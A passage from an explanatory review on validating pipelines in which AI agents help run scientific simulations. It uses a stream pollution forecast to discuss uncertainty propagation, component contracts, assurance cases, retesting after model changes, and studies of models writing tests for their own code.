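With the same speed, area and decay rate as in the original example, this gives 0.36 milligrams per litre. Each interface passes on some uncertainty, again as one standard deviation:

| Interface | Uncertainty passed on | Resulting uncertainty in the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Speed model to deck | 10% in speed | 6%, 11% or 16%, as explained below |
| River gauge to deck | 5% in discharge, the volume of water per second | 5% |
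| Laboratory to deck | 30% in decay rate | 3% |
| Closure to solver | 20% in mixing | 10% |
| Solver to report | 1% numerical error | 1% |

The speed affects the peak in several ways, as temperature did in the telescope. If the current is 1 per cent faster, the chemical has less time to spread and decay, which raises the peak by 0.6 per cent. The engineers calculate the area by dividing the discharge by the speed, so a higher speed also means a smaller area and less dilution, which raises the peak by another 1 per cent. The speed is also an input to the closure. If mixing increases in proportion to speed, the extra mixing lowers the peak by 0.5 per cent.

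The total depends on which routes the calculation includes:

| Routes included | Effect of the speed error | Total uncertainty in the peak | Chance of exceeding 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 6% | 13% | 0.6% |
| Travel time and area | 16% | 20% | 5% |
| Travel time, area and closure | 11% | 16% | 2% |

The chances assume that the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale. Under its 1 per cent rule, the town would keep the intake open if it used the calculation with only travel time, but would close it if it used the complete one.

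Giving each component its own value of "1.0 plus or minus 0.1" loses the connection between these routes. Jakeman and colleagues recommend Monte Carlo sampling, which can preserve that connection. In each run, the program draws one possible speed and uses it for the area, the deck and the closure. It also draws a discharge and a decay rate, picks one of the trained closures, runs the solver and records the peak. After thousands of runs, the share of peaks above 0.5 estimates the chance of exceeding the limit.

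The result can still be too optimistic. Closures trained on the same data may share a bias, as most of the 90 climate networks did, and the spread between them would not reveal it. The 2 per cent also does not account for mistakes by the agent or processes missing from the equation.

### Live use and retesting

Before relying on the pipeline, the town can run it in shadow operation alongside its existing method and compare both with the sensor readings. If the speed or depth leaves the tested range, the software can fall back on OTIS with a fixed D. Setting that D low makes the predicted peak too high, which is the safer mistake when deciding whether to close an intake.

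The pipeline needs retesting whenever the engineers change the language model, retrain the closure or use a different segment length. They can rerun the saved requests and dye releases with little effort. But if they keep adjusting the pipeline until it matches the same releases, those releases become calibration data too, and the team has to release more dye in the stream to get independent test data.

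## Arguing from tested parts to a trustworthy whole

Suppose the town's engineers have tested the closure, the solver and the agent, and all three have passed. They still need a reason to believe that the parts work together as a pipeline. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) reviewed 262 papers on validating agents and related systems. They concluded that component tests remain useful within a limited scope, but that failures often come from interactions among planners, tools and stored information. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a formal method for deriving properties of a whole system from properties of its parts.

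### Contracts between a closure and a solver

A contract consists of an assumption A about a component's inputs and a guarantee G about its outputs. The component meets the contract if G is true whenever A is true. Two contracts chain if the first guarantee implies the second assumption:

A₁ → G₁, G₁ → A₂ and A₂ → G₂, so A₁ → G₂

Take a closure that receives the speed of the current and returns the mixing coefficient D. A simple solver uses segments of 5 metres and steps of 1 second, and leaves out decay. It computes the new concentration in segment i as:

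(D/25 + u/10)Cᵢ₋₁ + (1 − 2D/25)Cᵢ + (D/25 − u/10)Cᵢ₊₁

The three weights add up to 1. If none of them is negative, the result is an average of old concentrations, so it can't be lower than the lowest or higher than the highest. The middle weight requires D to be at most 12.5. The last requires D to be at least 2.5u, which is 3 at a speed of 1.2 metres per second. The contracts are then:

| | Assumption | Guarantee |
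|---|---|---|
| Closure | The speed is between 0.5 and 1.2 | D is between 4 and 10 |
| Solver | The speed is at most 1.2, and D is between 3 and 12.5 | No concentration is negative or above the starting maximum |

Every number between 4 and 10 is also between 3 and 12.5, so one component's guarantee satisfies the next one's assumption. The engineers can also replace the closure without redoing the algebra. A new component is a safe replacement if it accepts at least the same inputs and guarantees at least as much about its outputs, according to the definition of refinement in *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026).

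The combined guarantee is modest. If the closure returns 4 where the true value is 8, both components still meet their contracts, but the computed peak is about 41 per cent too high.

Suppose a flood raises the speed to 2 metres per second, which is outside the training range, and the closure returns 15. The solver's middle weight becomes −0.2, so a polluted segment between two clean ones gets a negative concentration. An error that alternates from segment to segment grows by a factor of 1.4 at each step. Both components still satisfy their contracts, which don't cover that speed.

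A fixed rule that keeps D between 5 and 10 would restore the solver's guarantee at 2 metres per second, but the peak would still be about 22 per cent too high if the true value of D is 15. Checking the speed as well is safer. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a component report an unknown or degraded result when its assumptions fail.

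A learned component's assumptions are harder to state than a solver's. A range for each input is not enough, since a network trained on fast shallow water and slow deep water may do badly on fast deep water. Unless a fixed rule enforces the component's guarantee, the evidence for it is usually a sample of tests. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat contracts for learned components as records of expected behaviour that still need evidence.

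### Guarantees that depend on each other

A closure that also reads the concentrations forms a loop with the solver. Their contracts might be:

- **Closure:** if the edges of the cloud are no steeper than in the training data, D is accurate.
- **Solver:** if D is accurate, the edges of the cloud stay no steeper than in the training data.

Both statements can be true of a run in which the cloud is too steep and D is wrong, because neither assumption holds in that run. Combining the statements therefore doesn't rule out such a run. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns about this kind of circular reasoning.

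The engineers can avoid the circular reasoning by using induction. The starting cloud is known to be within the limit. If the cloud is within the limit at step n, the closure's D is accurate at that step, so the cloud is also within the limit at step n + 1. Every later cloud is therefore within the limit.

This argument requires the solver to preserve the limit exactly. If the solver guarantees only that the steepness grows by no more than 1 per cent per step, and the cloud starts at half the limit, the argument covers 69 steps. Later steps may also go well, but the contracts no longer guarantee that they will.

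An argument in continuous time has no next step to rely on. *Contract-Based Design for Hybrid Dynamical Systems and Invariance Properties* (2024) shows that ordinary contracts are enough for components connected in a chain, but gives a counterexample for a loop. For loops, it uses a stronger contract whose guarantee must last slightly longer than the assumption has held so far.

### Ten steps at 95 per cent

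If each of ten steps works 95 per cent of the time, multiplying gives 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent for the whole pipeline. This is correct only if the failures are independent and every step is needed. The same assumptions lie behind the earlier estimate of 56 per cent for a ten-stage version of the battery workflow. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Runs that succeed |
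|---|---|
| Failures are independent and every step is needed | 60% |
| No run has more than one failure | 50% |
| All ten steps fail in the same runs | 95% |
| An ambiguous request ruins every step in 4% of runs, and other failures are independent | 86% |
| Three of the ten steps only supply first guesses that a solver corrects | 70% |
| A check after each step catches 80% of failures, and one retry works 95% of the time | 89% |

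In every row except the last, each step on its own still works 95 per cent of the time. That rate also has to be measured on the inputs the step receives in the pipeline, because a step that works 95 per cent of the time on clean stored inputs may do worse on the output of the step before it.

When parts fail from shared causes, their failures fall in fewer runs, which makes a chain more reliable but backup checks less useful. Two checks that each miss 10 per cent of errors will together miss 1 per cent if their misses are independent, but 10 per cent if they miss the same errors.

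A check at the end makes accepted results more reliable, but it does not produce more correct results unless the pipeline tries again after a rejection. Suppose about 60 of 100 runs give correct results, and the check catches 80 per cent of wrong results and never rejects a correct one. It rejects about 32 of the wrong results and accepts about 8, so about 88 per cent of the accepted results are correct.

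### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Engineers often don't know whether failures are independent. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, present a tool that combines contracts without assuming that they are. If one contract holds with a probability of at least p₁ and another with at least p₂, both hold with a probability of at least:

p₁ + p₂ − 1

For two contracts at 95 and 99 per cent, the result is 94 per cent. For ten contracts at 95 per cent each, it is 50 per cent, the lowest figure in the table. The tool does assume that the pieces of evidence are independent. Under that assumption, two results with 99.9 per cent confidence each give a combined confidence of 99.8 per cent.

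Vin and colleagues tested the tool on a simulated car that has to brake before it gets too close to the car ahead. The car measures the distance with a radar, a laser and a camera, and uses the middle of the three readings. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy when the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy when the air is clear. The camera has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, the middle reading is accurate whatever the camera reports, because at least two of the three readings are close to the true distance.

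That proof covered 35 per cent of the simulated conditions, so the researchers could spend all their testing time on the other 65 per cent. After eight hours, they could show that the car kept its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of cases. When they tested the whole system as one unit for the same time, they could show only 91.55 per cent. The car was equally safe in both analyses, but the researchers could prove more about it in the first. In a second test, with a simulated drone, the figures were 99.81 and 99.61 per cent.

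These results depend on several assumptions. The simulated sensors added errors to the true distance, and the researchers assumed that the makers' guarantees were correct. They also assumed that the brakes work as specified at least 99 per cent of the time, so by the formula above, no amount of sensor testing could raise the overall figure above 99 per cent.

### An assurance case for the stream

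An assurance case sets out the whole argument so that other people can examine it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common structure with three elements: a claim, which is a statement that can be true or false; evidence, which is a set of facts such as test results; and an argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim.

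For the stream, the main claim might be that the forecast peak is accurate enough to decide whether to close the town's water intake, at the flows the engineers have tested. The argument is that the forecast will be accurate if these supporting claims are true:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The spill was 1 kilogram | The level in the tank before and after | A faulty gauge |
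| The deck matches the request | Code compares every setting in every run | The request itself |
| The concentrations stay within sensible limits | The algebra above, and a rule that limits D | D may be within the limits but inaccurate |
| The solver solves its equation | The error shrinks as expected on a manufactured solution | Conditions that the test leaves out |
| The speed is within 10 per cent | Comparison with a current meter | Unusual weather |
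| The mixing is within 20 per cent | Dye releases at two flows | Behaviour at other flows |
| The decay rate is within 30 per cent | Laboratory measurements | Differences between the stream and the laboratory water |
| The equation leaves out nothing important | The whole pipeline matches a dye release that nobody used to adjust it | The chemical may stick to sediment when the dye does not |

The last claim supports the step from the parts to the whole, because without it all the other claims could be true and the forecast could still be wrong.

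The engineers can find the weakest part of the argument by asking how large an error in each claim would matter, and how good the evidence against such an error is. Suppose the pipeline forecasts a peak of 0.36 milligrams per litre. The true peak would be 0.5 if the current were 35 per cent faster than estimated, if the mixing were about half as strong, or if the spill were 1.39 kilograms. An error in the decay rate matters less, because the peak would be only 0.40 even with no decay.

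The spilled mass is the weakest part of the argument. The figure comes from a single gauge, and every test of the software would pass even if it were wrong. A second estimate would help more than another thousand tests of the agent. A single confidence score for the whole case would hide this weakness. Zheng and colleagues recommend keeping proofs, test statistics and field observations separate, because they differ in strength and in the assumptions they need.

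Few of these proposals have been tried on a real system. Lee and colleagues offer four reusable patterns for assurance cases and apply one to a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaces one of two human reviewers who score companies' bids for contracts. On 200 invented bids, a human and the AI gave inconsistent results 2.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for two humans. Lee and colleagues conclude that the new process is no worse. The difference is very small, and agreement does not show that either reviewer was right.

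Vin and colleagues leave work on a real system for the future. Zheng and colleagues present a research agenda, Mirto and colleagues use constructed examples as case studies, and Schuler and colleagues illustrate their checkpoints with an imagined office assistant. None of these works tests its method on a scientific pipeline.

### When the same model writes the code and the tests

An agent can write a simulation and then write tests for it. If it misunderstood the request, the tests may contain the same misunderstanding.

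In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five language models had written, then asked the same models for tests. Tests written after the faulty code, in the same conversation, caught about 14 per cent of the faults, while tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone caught about 25 per cent. Both sets of tests ran similar shares of the code, so coverage does not explain the difference. Both rates are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to detect.

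A new conversation therefore helps, but most of the faults still got through. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) also had models write tests from a specification alone. Depending on the model, these tests accepted 16 to 87 per cent of wrong programs and only 30 to 56 per cent of correct, human-written ones. Claude Fable 5's tests accepted 87 per cent of the wrong programs and 56 per cent of the correct ones. The 87 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from only seven projects, but it gives no reason to treat a pass as evidence that a program is correct.

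*Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to conflict with this. For programs that models had repaired after a software upgrade, tests from the strongest model worked best, and models' tests of their own repairs did no worse than their tests of other models' repairs. That comparison covered only 21 tasks and four model families.

The results are compatible because Chen and colleagues used the models only to choose test inputs, and got the correct outputs by running the old program on the old software. In the other two experiments, the models also had to supply the correct answers. *Coding Triangle* (2025) separates the two jobs. The models' solutions scored up to 5 per cent higher than on the official tests when the models generated random inputs and a correct program supplied the answers, and up to 40 per cent higher when the models wrote the answers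 too.

The source of a checker's correct answers matters more than who wrote the checker. For a simulation, those answers can come from an exact formula, a conservation law, measurements or a solver that uses a different method. A proof kernel is independent by this standard even when the same model wrote the theorem and the proof, but somebody has to check that the theorem matches what they meant.

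Asking the same model again gives much weaker evidence. Engelhardt (2026) points out in *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* that two answers from one model share its biases, so their agreement means little.

### Code with a single user

Engelhardt also argues that agent-written simulation code needs more checking than a standard library. Millions of people have used the common linear algebra libraries, and their combined experience would have exposed most systematic errors. A simulation an agent writes for one project has "a population of one", so its user has to do all the testing that a library's users share.

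Traditional codes are opaque too. Physicists have called library routines for decades without reading them, and few people understand every part of a climate model. Engelhardt accepts this but argues that traditional codes differ from AI models in their testing, not in how easy they are to read.

That answer works well for the most popular libraries but less well for specialised research codes, many of which have only a few users. Wide use mainly exposes errors that users can notice. The error in one of AlphaGeometry's published proofs, for example, went unreported for almost two years. Even a solver with thousands of users may never have been run under a new project's conditions.

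The argument still supports the practical rule of keeping new code small. An agent that writes an input deck for OTIS, an established program, adds only a few lines of text, which ordinary code can check. An agent that writes its own solver creates much more to test, though the solver can build up its own track record through wider use or comparison with an older program. Engelhardt's paper draws on teaching experience and does not experimentally compare the error rates of the two kinds of code.

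### What to retest after a change

Retesting everything after each change is safe but takes a lot of work. In a network trained as a single unit, a change to one input can alter how the network uses all the others. Schuler and colleagues trace this problem to a 2015 machine learning paper by Sculley and colleagues, which named it "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Parts that depend on each other's errors, like the modules of a climate model, cause a similar problem.

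Contracts can limit the retesting. Zheng and colleagues argue that engineers need to retest only the updated component if it still meets its old contract. But the contract has to include everything the other components rely on. If the meaning of the data passed between components changes, several later claims may fail. A contract that required only accuracy and the right format would have missed the mismatch between ECMWF's improved weather analysis and AIFS.

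For the stream pipeline, the requalification that the National Academies committee recommends could be divided like this:

| Change | Evidence that usually still holds | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New language model | Tests of the solver and the closure | Saved requests with known decks, including incomplete requests and failed runs |
| Retrained closure | Comparison of decks with requests; the solver's code verification | The closure's range and accuracy; long coupled runs; the dye releases |
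| New solver version or time step | The speed model's accuracy; laboratory measurements of decay | The manufactured solution; any behaviour that the release notes mention; deck settings; coupled runs |
| New unit or meaning for a value | Tests inside components that do not use the value | Every component that reads or writes the value, tested together |

A new time step requires coupled runs because the closure may have learned to offset the old numerical error.

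Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of test matters after an upgrade, using 73 tasks based on documented changes in Python, Node.js and the database program SQLite. Many of the changes cause no error message. For example, Python's sum function became more accurate, so new totals no longer matched stored ones. The researchers built every possible repair from a set of code fragments and counted how many wrong repairs passed each test.

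Tests on typical inputs let through 41 per cent of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that targeted the change described in the release notes reduced this to 6.5 per cent, and the tests rejected only about 1 per cent of correct repairs.

The gain was less certain when models wrote whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran normally, the extra input cut the share that passed from 52 to 11 per cent for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71 to 48 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna, which made few mistakes but ones that were harder to catch. None of the tasks involved a physics solver, though the method would be easy to apply to one. If a new version of a solver treats the end of the channel differently, the engineers should test a cloud that reaches the end, because their usual test, with the cloud in the middle, would miss the change.

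Lee and colleagues note that the company behind a language model may update it without notice. Engineers can check for this by recording the model's version in every run and repeating saved requests on a schedule. Mirto and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes make old evidence invalid. Only 14 of the 262 papers in their review dealt mainly with whether evidence stays valid over time.

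### Who answers for the result

The stream pipeline might combine a company's language model, a government agency's solver, a university's closure and the town's own harness. If the forecast is wrong, a complete log can show which component failed, but not who should have prevented the failure. Mirto and colleagues distinguish the ability to reconstruct events from accountability, which is the division of responsibility among people and organisations.

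Contracts help divide responsibility. If the speed was within the closure's stated range and D was outside its guaranteed limits, the university has to explain why. If the speed was 2 metres per second, the town's engineers used the closure outside its range. In the braking example, the sensor makers likewise answer for accuracy under their stated conditions, and the carmaker has to show that the car is safe under all other conditions.

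Many components come with no guarantee. Open-source licences usually exclude any warranty, and a company that sells a general language model does not promise that it will write a correct simulator input file for a particular stream. The pipeline's builders have to test whatever its suppliers do not guarantee, or avoid depending on it.

Engelhardt places final responsibility on the scientist who presents the result. In his view, choosing the question and the physical model remains the scientist's job however capable the AI becomes, and work is safe to delegate only if the scientist can still check the output. This is a reasonable standard for a student's simulation, but no one person can check every part of a large pipeline. The team can instead name a person to answer for each claim in the assurance case. A hydrologist might answer for the mixing, a programmer for the comparison of decks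 with requests, and the tank's owner for the spilled mass. Someone also has to answer for the main claim, including the argument that the supporting claims are enough to establish it. Here, that should be the official who decides whether the intake stays open, or an engineer the official appoints before the spill.
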